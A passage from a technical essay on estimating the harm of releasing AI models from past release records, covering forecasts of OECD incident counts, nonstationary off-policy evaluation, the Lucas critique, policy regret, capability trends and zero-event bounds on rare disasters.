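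The study also shows that accurate predictions can still lead to a bad policy. Predicted risks closely matched actual infection rates across the whole range. Yet when Ribers and Ullrich replaced the doctors' decisions with a single risk threshold for every case, no threshold reduced prescriptions overall without leaving more infections untreated. The doctors had information from examining the patient that the algorithm lacked.

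The test was possible because the laboratory result does not depend on the prescription. Ribers and Ullrich know whether antibiotics would have been appropriate for every patient in the data, including those who did not get any. The results apply only to consultations in which doctors ordered a laboratory test, about 15 per cent of first consultations for suspected urinary tract infections. AI developers have no equivalent for harm in the outside world, because the harm from an open release occurs only if the release takes place.

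### A forecast of incident counts

A published forecast of AI incidents shows how difficult it is to score even a prediction. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projected the monthly number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor, using data from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count rose from about 20 at the start of that period to more than 500 by late 2023, and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

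They use exponential smoothing, which updates an estimate of the current level each month:

$$\text{new level} = \alpha \times \text{latest count} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{previous level}.$$

Exponential smoothing works like a rolling window, except that each month counts for less as it gets older. Under steady drift and independent noise, setting the smoothing weight $\alpha = 2/(m+1)$ gives the same expected squared error as an average over $m$ months, so a six-month window corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.29. The basic version forecasts the same value for every future month. To project growth, the analyst has to add a trend, and a forecast several years ahead depends almost entirely on that trend.

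| Scenario of Cebrian and colleagues | Monthly incidents and hazards by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Worst case, unchecked adoption | Possibly more than 2,500 |
| Average case, regulation slows growth | Around 1,000 |
| Best case, strong oversight | Possibly below the level at the time of the forecast |

Cebrian and colleagues report no out-of-sample test of these projections, and the 82-month series is too short for a convincing one. Testing a five-year forecast would leave at most 22 months for the first window, and the few forecasts that could be scored would all cover nearly the same period.

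Later counts aren't a reliable test of the forecast either. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the organisation replaced its classification method in November 2024, just after the forecast's data end. It now uses language models instead of older machine-learning techniques. The later counts therefore measure something different from the series that Cebrian and colleagues projected. The OECD is also reclassifying earlier events with the new method, so the historical series is changing too.

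The available figures suggest how much the method may matter. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the monitor's growth in 2025 at about 330 reports a month, well below the old series' level in late 2023. The monitor's total was about 18,935 when its newest entry was from 10 November 2026, and about 19,565 when its newest was from 2 December, a rise of 630 entries in 22 days, or roughly 870 a month. Some of these may be older events that the OECD had reclassified.

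Changes in counting could explain some or all of the movement in these figures when they are read as one series, in which incidents fall by more than half after early 2024 and then almost triple. For the same reason, the rate of 870 is not evidence that the forecast was too low, even though it is already close to the average case for 2030. A cleaner test would apply the same smoothing method to the reclassified series up to October 2024 and score its forecasts on the months since. This would evaluate the method, but not the published numbers.

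The scenarios also differ in the strength of regulation, and a single series of counts is not enough to separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Cebrian and colleagues offer an analogy from data on more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. In June 2023 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to make such prompts less effective, and their number fell. They compare the observed decline with a projection of what would have happened without the update. Because the update did happen, the projection cannot be checked against later data. It is based on about six months of earlier prompts, and the comparison counts the effects of anything else that changed that summer as effects of the update.

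### Performance in other states of the world

An out-of-sample test on a long, well-kept record still covers only one history. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, argue that scores on realised data "cannot yield generalizable lessons". Their main targets are cross-validation and prediction contests with a hidden test set, but the argument also applies to rolling tests. Such scores measure how a rule did with the data that happened to arrive, while a decision-maker needs to know how it would do with other data that could have arrived, and in a future that may differ from the past.

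They propose listing the possible states of the world and calculating the rule's expected loss in each one, averaged over all the samples that state could produce. The formula for window length makes this easy in a simple case. With noise of 10, the squared errors are:

| Increase in expected harm per month | 3-month window | 6-month window | 24-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 17 | 4 |
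| 1 | 37 | 29 | 160 |
| 2 | 49 | 66 | 629 |

If the record comes from a stable period, a rolling test will tend to favour the 24-month window. That window suits the stable period, but it would predict very poorly if harm began to rise by 2 a month. The six-month window's error is never more than about 16 above the lowest error of the three, compared with 29 for the three-month window and 580 for the 24-month one. Dominitz and Manski favour choosing rules by this worst-case shortfall, which they call maximum regret.

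The disagreement is partly about when the future resembles the past. As Dominitz and Manski recount, the statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy on test data is the measure of a model. David Cox replied that this may work when the conditions are the same as those behind the data, but that predictions under quite different conditions are much more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed. Predicting the harm from a new AI model with new abilities looks more like predicting under different conditions.

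A reviewer of Dominitz and Manski's paper defended out-of-sample tests by pointing to the breakthroughs machine learning has made while relying on them. Dominitz and Manski attribute the breakthroughs to more data, faster computers and new methods, and worry that researchers publish mainly the tests that succeed. They may be right about the causes of progress, but the tests still have a more modest use in identifying rules that don't work. In the antibiotic study, the thresholds looked excellent in hindsight, and only a test on later months showed that aiming for the full reduction would often break the policy's own constraint.

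A weakness of the alternative is that the analyst has to list the states. The table above covers three rates of increase and independent noise, and a rule that does well in those cases may fail if harm falls for a year and then doubles. Dominitz and Manski also concede that the calculations are not yet feasible for complex models, such as one that predicts blocked heart arteries from over 16,000 patient characteristics. A rolling test needs no list of states and can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, provided it occurred during the record.

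A poor out-of-sample score is therefore more informative than a good one. If a release rule repeatedly does badly in the months just after its fitting window, by a margin too large for chance, it has failed under conditions close to those it was fitted to. A good score shows only that the rule held up under the changes in the record.

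## When past releases stop representing the next one

A release rule can do well in every test on past months and still fail on the next model, because that model may change how a release leads to harm. Some changes make the estimate of expected harm wrong without affecting whether opening or restricting the model brings more welfare. The developer can then still choose between the two, since it only has to know which is better, but it can't rely on the estimate to buy insurance, fund defences or stay below a legal limit on damage.

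### Trends that cancel

Suppose harm under restricted release is 1 in the first month and rises by 1 every month, while opening the model always adds 2 to harm and 3 to benefit. Over 24 months, harm would average 12.5 under restriction and 14.5 under open release. In month 25, it will be 25 under restriction and 27 under open release. Both averages underestimate harm in month 25 by 12.5, but the difference between the policies is still 2, and opening the model still adds 1 to welfare.

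Kitagawa and colleagues show that any trend common to both options cancels in this way, even a random walk, which has no fixed level to return to. The link that their method assumes between past and future welfare, which they call invariance of the welfare ordering, can therefore hold without stationarity. Let $b_t$ be the expected welfare gain from opening the model in period $t$ instead of restricting it, and let $\bar{b}$ be its average over the past periods. With two options, the condition holds if $b_T$ and $\bar{b}$ have the same sign, so that the ranking persists, and

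$$|b_T| \le c\,|\bar{b}|$$

for some fixed number $c$. The constant $c$ limits how much more is at stake in the next period than in the past, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to it. If the gain has always been between 1 and 5 and stays in that range, $c = 5$ is enough. The same data then give a bound five times as high as they would if the gain never changed.

The trend cancels in expectation but still adds noise to the estimate. If the developer in the example had decided by coin toss, the reweighted estimate of the added harm would have a standard error of 6.2, three times the effect. If harm had stayed at its first-month level, the standard error would be 0.8. The developer can reduce the standard error to about 0.6 by using the previous month's harm to predict each month's harm and subtracting that prediction.

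No test on the record can confirm the condition, because $b_T$ belongs to a period that hasn't happened yet. Kitagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can be restrictive when people believe cause and effect work differently now than in the past.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose opening a model added 3 units of welfare in each of 20 past periods and will remove 10 in the next, because the next model can do something that earlier ones could not. Any method that ranks policies by past welfare will rank opening the next model first, which leads to a regret of 10. With 200 such past periods, the developer would only be more confident in the same wrong choice. Since $\bar{b}$ is 3 and $b_T$ is −10, no value of $c$ satisfies the condition.

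If opening the model keeps causing a loss of 10 units per period, and the developer bases its decisions on the average gain since the start, that average takes six periods to fall to zero. By then the developer has lost all 60 units it had gained. An average over the latest four periods or fewer would turn negative after one bad period. But no averaging window prevents the first loss, and if the developer published the model's weights in that period, restricting access again would not end the harm.

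### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason why past relationships may break down when a government changes its policy. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which looked like a trade-off a government could exploit. But the relationship depended on what workers and firms expected the government to do, so it could disappear once they expected higher inflation. Estrella and Fuhrer, in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, explain more generally that people who look ahead base their decisions partly on forecasts of what policymakers will do, and that a visible change in the policy rule should change those forecasts.

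Attackers, users and rival developers can change their behavior in response to a release rule. Suppose a developer has kept its models open in some months and closed in others, on no fixed schedule, and each open month added 2 units of harm and 3 of benefit. It now announces that its models will always be open. Attackers who thought it wasn't worth building tools for a model that might close next month start building them, and the added harm rises to 6. Businesses also come to rely on the model, and the added benefit rises to 5. Each open month now brings a net loss of 1 instead of the net gain of 1 in the record.

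If users respond to a dependable rule more strongly than attackers do, the rule is better than you would estimate from past releases. A promise of permanent restriction might also lead a rival to open its own model and take the customers. Restriction would then prevent less harm than it did when nobody expected it to last.

Carry-over is a different problem, because there past decisions affect present harm. Here, expected future decisions affect it. Two developers that have made exactly the same decisions so far can face different levels of harm if only one of them has promised to continue. A potential outcome then has to include the rule $r$ that people believe is in force, as well as the decisions:

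$$Y_t(d_1, \dots, d_t;\, r).$$

Kitagawa and colleagues discuss this problem for a central bank. A single decision to set a high or low interest rate leaves the bank's general rule unchanged, so data collected under that rule can inform the decision. A new rule changes both the interest rates the bank will set and how the economy responds to any given rate.

Kitagawa and colleagues suggest treating the rule itself as the decision and reweighting each period by the probability that its rule was in force. This requires that the analyst know which rule applied when, that the candidate rule was in force for part of the record, and that people knew the rule and acted on it. Kitagawa and colleagues leave open how well this would work in practice. If a developer has changed its release rule twice in three years, the record contains 36 months but only three spells, each under one rule, and the first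 months of each spell may reflect what people expected from the previous one.

### What can replace stationarity

Several methods estimate how a policy will perform in a changing process, but each assumes that something else stays the same. The following table shows three simple forecasts of the welfare gain from opening a model, based on six past periods in which the gain was measured without error. The seasonal forecast treats odd and even periods as different seasons.

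| Past gains | True next gain | Average of last three | Straight line | Average of same season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 6, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4.3 |
| 6, 1, 6, 1, 6, 1 | 6 | 2.7 | 2 | 6 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | −10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each forecast is exactly right for one pattern. In the second row, the straight-line forecast has the wrong sign, so a developer who followed it would restrict a model they should open. None of the forecasts predicts the reversal in the last row.

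Giving recent data more weight, through a rolling window or weights that shrink with age, can work if the process changes little over the periods weighted most heavily. Kitagawa and colleagues allow such weights in their method but leave the theory for later work. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) warn in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* that even a short window can cause enough bias to make a confidence interval invalid. In the earlier example of steadily rising harm, the six-month window had the lowest error. If the noise is normally distributed, a nominal 95 per cent interval around that window's average contains the true expected harm about 86 per cent of the time, while the interval from a 24-month window almost never does.

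**Known break points.** Liu and colleagues assume that the process is stable between changes and that the analyst knows when the changes happened. They use the old data only to predict outcomes, and correct the predictions with new data. In the simplest case, the estimate for a policy is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average predicted harm} + \text{average of } w_i\,(\text{actual} - \text{predicted harm}),$$

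where the second average covers only outcomes since the latest break, and $w_i$ is the usual weight for the difference between the policy followed and the policy considered.

Suppose the old data predict a harm of 4 in calm months and 20 in tense ones under open release, and half of all months are tense. The predicted average is then 12. A new model has been open for four months, with a harm of 6 in each of three calm months and 22 in the one tense month. Every prediction was too low by 2, so the estimate is 12 + 2 = 14. The plain average of the four months is only 10, because just one of them was tense. If the old predictions were poor, the estimate would be noisier but still unbiased.

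The correction needs outcomes from after the break. An unreleased model has none, so the developer has only the old predictions when deciding whether to release it.

**Unknown break points.** *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) looks for the breaks in the data. Its detector compares average outcomes in the $w$ periods before and after each date, and marks a break where the gap is largest and exceeds a threshold. The detector's guarantee requires every stable stretch to last more than $4w$ periods and every break to change the average outcome by a minimum amount.

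These conditions suit a website with thousands of visits better than a monthly record of harm. For a break half the size of the range of possible outcomes, the theorem requires a window of about 400 periods to give 95 per cent confidence. The bound is conservative, and a detector may work with less data, but a developer's major model changes are much less than 1,600 months apart.

The detector can also pick up only changes that affect outcomes under the policy in use. If open release becomes far more dangerous while the developer is restricting its models, the observed harm may not change. Hong and colleagues also try a hidden Markov model, which allows earlier conditions to return. It did better in their experiments, but they have no error guarantee for it. Both approaches assume that the policy's own actions do not cause the changes.

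An earlier method, Prognosticator, uses reweighting to estimate how well a policy would have done in each past period, then fits a trend to these estimates and extends it to forecast the policy's future value. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, object that the single-period estimates are noisy when each period has little data, and that a simple trend often extrapolates badly.

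They use recurring features of time instead, such as the day of the week or the season. Their method splits the expected outcome into a part that depends on the recurring feature and a remainder. To estimate performance next December, it gives extra weight to past Decembers and uses a regression to predict how the remainder will differ. The estimate is unbiased if that regression correctly predicts the differences between past Decembers and the next one.

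The method requires a feature that has occurred before. Shimizu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and recommendation data, where weekends and holidays recur, but the first model that can find serious software flaws on its own has no earlier counterpart. An analyst can always meet the requirement with a broad feature, such as "a month with a new model", but then everything that distinguishes the next model from earlier ones falls into the remainder.

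Past decisions can change the outcomes of later ones. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that can walk or run to complete a daily task. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and reduces later rewards for both. If each run reduces all later rewards by 1 per cent, a robot that always runs will earn less than 8 a day from day 24, and after 48 days its total will be lower than that of a robot that always walks. On any given day, running still earns more than walking, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep choosing to run.

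A developer might make the same mistake if each open release helps attackers build tools and skills that also make later months of restricted release worse. Chandak and colleagues correct for this by reweighting twice. They first estimate how well a policy would have done in each past period. They then estimate how its performance would have changed from one period to the next if it had been in use throughout, and project this change forward.

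This approach replaces stationarity with the assumption that conditions may change but always respond to a policy in the same way, and that past performance contains enough information to predict the next change. For AI, the effect of one open release on later harm would have to follow the same law for each generation of models. Chandak and colleagues accept that some such structure is necessary, because useful predictions may be impossible if conditions change arbitrarily, even when the policy does not cause the change.

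### Methods that assume nothing about the process

Some methods come with guarantees for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent. One of these is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose a developer publishes an upper limit for harm at the start of each month and wants harm to exceed it in 10 per cent of months. Let $q_t$ be the limit, and let $e_t$ be 1 if harm exceeds it and 0 otherwise. With a target miss rate $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\eta$, one version of the method updates the limit by

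$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

With a step size of 5, the limit rises by 4.5 after a miss and falls by 0.5 after any other month. If harm always lies between 0 and 100, the limit can never move far outside that range, because a negative limit is always exceeded and a limit above 100 never is. Adding up the updates shows that the limit's total movement is $\eta$ times the number of misses above or below target. A bound on the limit therefore also bounds the misses:

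$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n} (e_t - \alpha)\right| \le \frac{100 + \eta}{\eta} = 21.$$

Over 20 years, the share of months with a miss will be within 9 percentage points of the target, whatever happens. Over two years, the bound is too loose to be useful. A step size of 50 reduces the bound from 21 misses to 3, but the limit then jumps by 45 after every miss.

Even a tight bound of this kind would not be an estimate of risk. A forecaster who had learned nothing about harm could set the limit at 100 in nine months out of ten and below 0 in the tenth, and harm would exceed the limit in exactly 10 per cent of months on every sequence. The guarantee covers the average over the months that occurred, not the expected harm in the next month given the history. The method also treats a miss by 1 the same as a miss by 1,000, so the miss rate does not determine the average harm.

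Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that the two aims can conflict. If months are independent and the process never changes, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would set the same limit every month. Over 400 months, the forecaster would expect 40 misses, with a standard deviation of 6. A rule that keeps the count within 2 or 3 of the target must therefore sometimes set limits that are too high or too low for the actual risk.

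Gui and colleagues find that one method can keep the gap between the actual and target miss rates within a permitted limit on every sequence, provided the limit shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ periods. When observations are independent, the same method also approaches the ideal forecaster as fast as one designed for independent data. Under a stricter limit, every method does worse.

A guarantee about the risk at a particular time needs further assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a more flexible version of the method. Its error bound also applies to coverage given the past if that coverage changes smoothly as the method adjusts its target. Harm that is usually zero and occasionally enormous would violate this condition, because a tiny change in the target can move the limit on harm from zero to the harm of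 a disaster.

### Policy regret

Online learning chooses decisions as well as forecasts. After each period the algorithm sees the loss from its decision, here harm minus benefit, and adjusts its next choice. The usual guarantee is that its total loss will not be much higher than that of the best single decision in hindsight. Writing $\ell_t$ for the loss in period $t$, the regret relative to always choosing $y$ is

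$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\ell_t(d_1,\dots,d_t) - \ell_t(d_1,\dots,d_{t-1},y)\right].$$

The second term replaces only the latest decision and keeps the history that the algorithm's own choices produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that nobody could experience that combination. They propose policy regret, which compares the algorithm with what would have happened under $y$ from the start:

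$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\ell_t(d_1,\dots,d_t) - \ell_t(y,\dots,y)\right].$$

In the earlier carry-over example, a developer that always opens its model has a loss of 7 − 3 = 4 each month after the first. If it restricted the model for just one month, its loss that month would be 5, because the delayed harm of 3 from the previous opening would be added to the loss of 2 from restricting. By the usual measure, then, it has no regret about opening. But if it had always restricted the model, its loss would be only 2 a month, so its policy regret grows by 2 every month.

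*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that the usual measure of regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to past choices. An algorithm can even keep its regret low by triggering a reaction that makes every alternative look equally bad.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if the environment's memory is unlimited. In their proof, one possible first decision causes a loss of 1 in every later period, whatever the algorithm does next, and any other first decision causes none. If an algorithm has some chance of making the wrong first decision, its expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of periods. Publishing dangerous weights could similarly cause harm in every later period, whatever the developer does next.

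If past decisions affect losses for at most $m$ periods, policy regret can be bounded. The algorithm holds each decision for more than $m$ periods and learns from the average loss over that block, so that most of the delayed harm counts against the decision that caused it. For a choice between a few options, the bound on policy regret over $n$ periods grows as $n^{2/3}$. The bound on regret per period therefore shrinks, but halving it takes eight times as many periods. If effects carry over for six months, each decision has to last at least seven months, and three years of data contain only five complete blocks.

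Even low policy regret would mean only that the developer had done about as well as the best fixed decision would have over those periods, and all the available decisions might have been terrible. The guarantee also covers the algorithm's total loss over time, so it gives no estimate of the expected harm from the next model.

### How fast frontier models are changing

Measurements from 2026 show that the capabilities of frontier models are growing rapidly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. At these rates,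 the newest model in a two-year record could complete tasks roughly 50 to 300 times as long as the oldest.

The measurements also have limits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that reduced the time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so the series cannot show whether growth has since slowed or sped up.

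The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks. On this index, progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth after April 2024 was about 90 per cent faster than before. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). This is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since September 2024.

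Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve completely, changed much more suddenly. The best score was 0.5 per cent when the benchmark was released in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Both September scores come from the same day, so the gap between them reflects the software around the model.

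An analyst who looked only at Epoch's index might extrapolate its trend, while one who looked only at ARC-AGI-3 might look for a sudden change. If the index's steady trend continues, it supports an assumption like that of Chandak and colleagues, that the way things change stays fixed, but only for index points. Harm could stay low while the index rises by 20 points, then jump when a model reaches the capability level that a certain attack requires.

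Safeguards and access are changing too. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI first treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026, and classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in September. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. "Open release" therefore meant something different in September than in January, so even months with the same recorded decision may not be comparable.

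### From capability to harm

A simple model shows what else an analyst would have to measure. For one kind of misuse, expected harm is roughly

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{share that pass the safeguards} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, 10 per cent get past the safeguards, 5 per cent of those succeed, and each success causes 2 units of damage. Expected harm is 10 units a month. A new model doubles the success rate, but better safeguards let only 4 per cent of attempts through, so expected harm falls to 8. If attackers then find a way to get 10 per cent through again, it rises to 20. Capability benchmarks mainly help estimate the success rate, and their tasks may differ from real attacks.

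An analyst could use usage logs to estimate how many people attempt misuse, although the logs would miss attackers who run published weights on their own computers. Adversarial tests and confirmed cases of misuse could help estimate how often attempts get past the safeguards. Trials that compare people with and without access to a model could measure how much it improves their chances of success. To estimate the damage, the analyst would also need to know how quickly victims detect and repair it. The effect of a release includes only the harm that attackers could not have caused with other tools.

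Some kinds of harm may change slowly enough for past data to be useful. If existing models already make convincing deepfakes, a more capable model may add little harm, because the number of scams depends more on how many criminals try and how well banks block the payments. The available series support this only weakly. Abraham and colleagues' deepfake count, adjusted for use, was close to its historical average, and Mengesha and colleagues' usage-based estimate of bad chatbot responses grew by a factor of 1.7 in a year. Both changes are small compared with the growth in time horizons.

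For such harms, the ranking of policies is also more likely to stay the same, as long as safeguards do not change much. The argument is weakest for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where developers restrict models because a lack of skill may have been what held attackers back.

A developer can therefore estimate different kinds of harm separately, but accurate estimates of the kinds that change slowly do not ensure an accurate total. Suppose monthly harm under open release has been 10 units, with 9 from slow-changing kinds and 1 from cyberattacks. If the next model raises harm from cyberattacks to 20 and the rest stays at 9, the total will be 29. A forecast based on past releases would still be 10, even though it was right about the slow-changing kinds.

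## What a record without disasters shows about rare harms

A short record can easily contain no disasters, as in the block bootstrap example, and this becomes more likely the rarer they are. Suppose each release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster costs 10,000 units of harm. This risk adds 10 to the expected harm of every release. Yet 30 releases have only a 3 per cent chance of including a disaster, because

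$$1 - 0.999^{30} \approx 0.03.$$

Disasters add nothing to average harm per release in the 97 per cent of records that contain none, and at least 333 in the rest. Their contribution is therefore not close to the expected value of 10 in any single record.

### The bound from zero events

A clean record still rules out some probabilities. If releases are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of causing a disaster, the chance of $n$ clean releases in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent fits the record badly. The largest $p$ that remains solves

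$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After thirty releases without a disaster, the upper limit on the chance of disaster per release is still about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To get that limit down to 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 releases without a disaster, which would take 2,500 years at one release a month.

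If the true probability were higher than 9.5 per cent, a clean record of this length would have been less than 5 per cent likely. This doesn't make 9.5 per cent an estimate of the risk, nor does it mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true probability is lower.

The limit rises if the releases share weaknesses. Suppose the 30 releases form ten groups of three, each group built on one underlying model, and a fatal flaw in a model would always show up in all three of its releases. The record then contains ten independent trials, and the limit is 26 per cent. The limit also rises if some releases are too recent to count, because a disaster may take months to develop. If the releases are independent but the latest six are too recent, the limit is 11.7 per cent.

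The same calculation applies to self-driving cars on a larger scale. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite a RAND Corporation calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Strigini (2021) quotes the equivalent in time as 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars.

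### Probability and severity

The expected harm from disasters is their probability multiplied by their average severity, and the zero-event bound limits only the probability. If no disaster can cause more than 10,000 units of harm, thirty releases without a disaster give an upper bound of 950 units on this expected harm per release. Lowering that bound to 10 units would take almost 3,000 releases without a disaster.

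A clean record puts no upper limit on expected harm unless severity is capped. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster with a harm of 10 million adds 10,000 to expected harm, yet the same clean record would still occur 97 per cent of the time.

Knowing that every disaster does finite damage isn't enough either. Suppose the damage $S$ from a disaster follows the rule

$$\Pr(S > s) = s^{-a} \quad \text{for } s \ge 1.$$

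If the damage from a disaster follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent $a$, the mean damage is $a/(a-1)$ when $a$ is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. A record without disasters contains no information about $a$, yet small differences in $a$ can change the mean greatly. The mean is 11 when $a = 1.1$ and 101 when $a = 1.01$. The two distributions are similar for ordinary cases, since the chance of damage above 100 is 0.6 per cent under the first and 1 per cent under the second.

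Any cap therefore has to come from outside the record. The number of accounts or machines that an attack could reach might provide one. The limit in an insurance policy would not provide one, because it caps only what the insurer pays, not the damage to everyone else.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know more about a model than its release record shows. A Bayesian analysis combines that knowledge with the record by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about $p$ before seeing the record.

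When no disaster has occurred, the estimate of expected harm depends heavily on the prior. After 30 clean releases, a uniform prior, which treats all values of the disaster probability $p$ as equally likely, gives an expected probability of 3.1 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.6 per cent. If each disaster causes 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm per release is 312 units under the uniform prior and 161 under the Jeffreys prior. Analysts rarely have evidence for either prior.

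In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, rather than choosing a complete prior. The analyst then considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs and reports the result from the least favourable one. Researchers have applied the method to nuclear protection systems, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to self-driving cars.

In the main example, the analyst is 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Let $\theta$ be this prior confidence, $\epsilon$ the fatality rate the engineers aimed for, and $b$ the human rate. The analyst wants to be 95 per cent confident that the car's rate is no higher than $b$.

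The least favourable prior makes good and bad cars as hard to tell apart as the stated beliefs allow. It puts all the probability of a good car at $\epsilon$, the worst rate that still counts as good. The remaining probability goes just above $b$, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the one most likely to have a clean record. After $n$ clean miles, confidence in the car is then

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

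The odds in favour of the car start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(19/9)}{b-\epsilon} \approx 69 \text{ million miles},$$

a quarter of the RAND figure. With prior confidence of only 10 per cent, the car needs 476 million miles. And no amount of clean driving can support a claim that the rate is below $\epsilon$, since the analyst has stated no belief about such low rates.

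The same formula shows that a short record adds little to confidence that a probability is very low. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that each release has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, and wants to claim that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. Thirty clean releases raise its confidence in that claim from 90 to 90.02 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 8,300 clean releases.

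Expected harm needs a separate calculation. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that is least favourable for one quantity can give dangerously optimistic results for another. The worst case for expected harm is a process far more dangerous than one just above the 1-in-10,000 limit, but that still had a fair chance of a clean record. In the example, with damage capped at 10,000, this process has a disaster probability of about 3.4 per cent.

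| Calculation | Expected harm per release from disasters |
|---|---|
| Worst case before any release | 1,000 |
| Worst case after 30 clean releases | 13 |
| After 30 clean releases, using the wrong prior | 0.2 |

Thirty releases without a disaster are therefore quite informative about expected harm, because they make it unlikely that the process is very dangerous. But the figure of 13 depends on the developer's prior belief, and would be 91 if the developer had been only 50 per cent confident beforehand.

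Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. They also put some weight on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can check thoroughly, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Frontier AI models have no comparable track record, so a figure like 90 per cent would have to come mainly from tests and expert judgement.

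### Using safe operation to justify the next step

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further operation a clean record can justify at an acceptable level of risk, without requiring proof that the failure rate is tiny.

Let $P$ be the prior probability that the system has no fault capable of causing a disaster. The analyst assumes nothing about how often the system fails if it does have such a fault. The system has operated safely for an exposure of $T$, such as miles driven or requests handled, and the developer is considering a further exposure of $kT$. If $u$ is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the record safely, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a disaster in the next step:

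$$\frac{(1-P)\left(u - u^{1+k}\right)}{P + (1-P)\,u}.$$

A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably get through the next step too. The worst case lies in between. When the next exposure is as large as the past one ($k = 1$), the maximum over $u$ is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}.$$

With $P = 0.9$, the chance of a disaster is at most 2.6 per cent. Bishop and colleagues work out the prior confidence that other steps require:

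| Next exposure as a multiple of past exposure | For 90% confidence of no disaster | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

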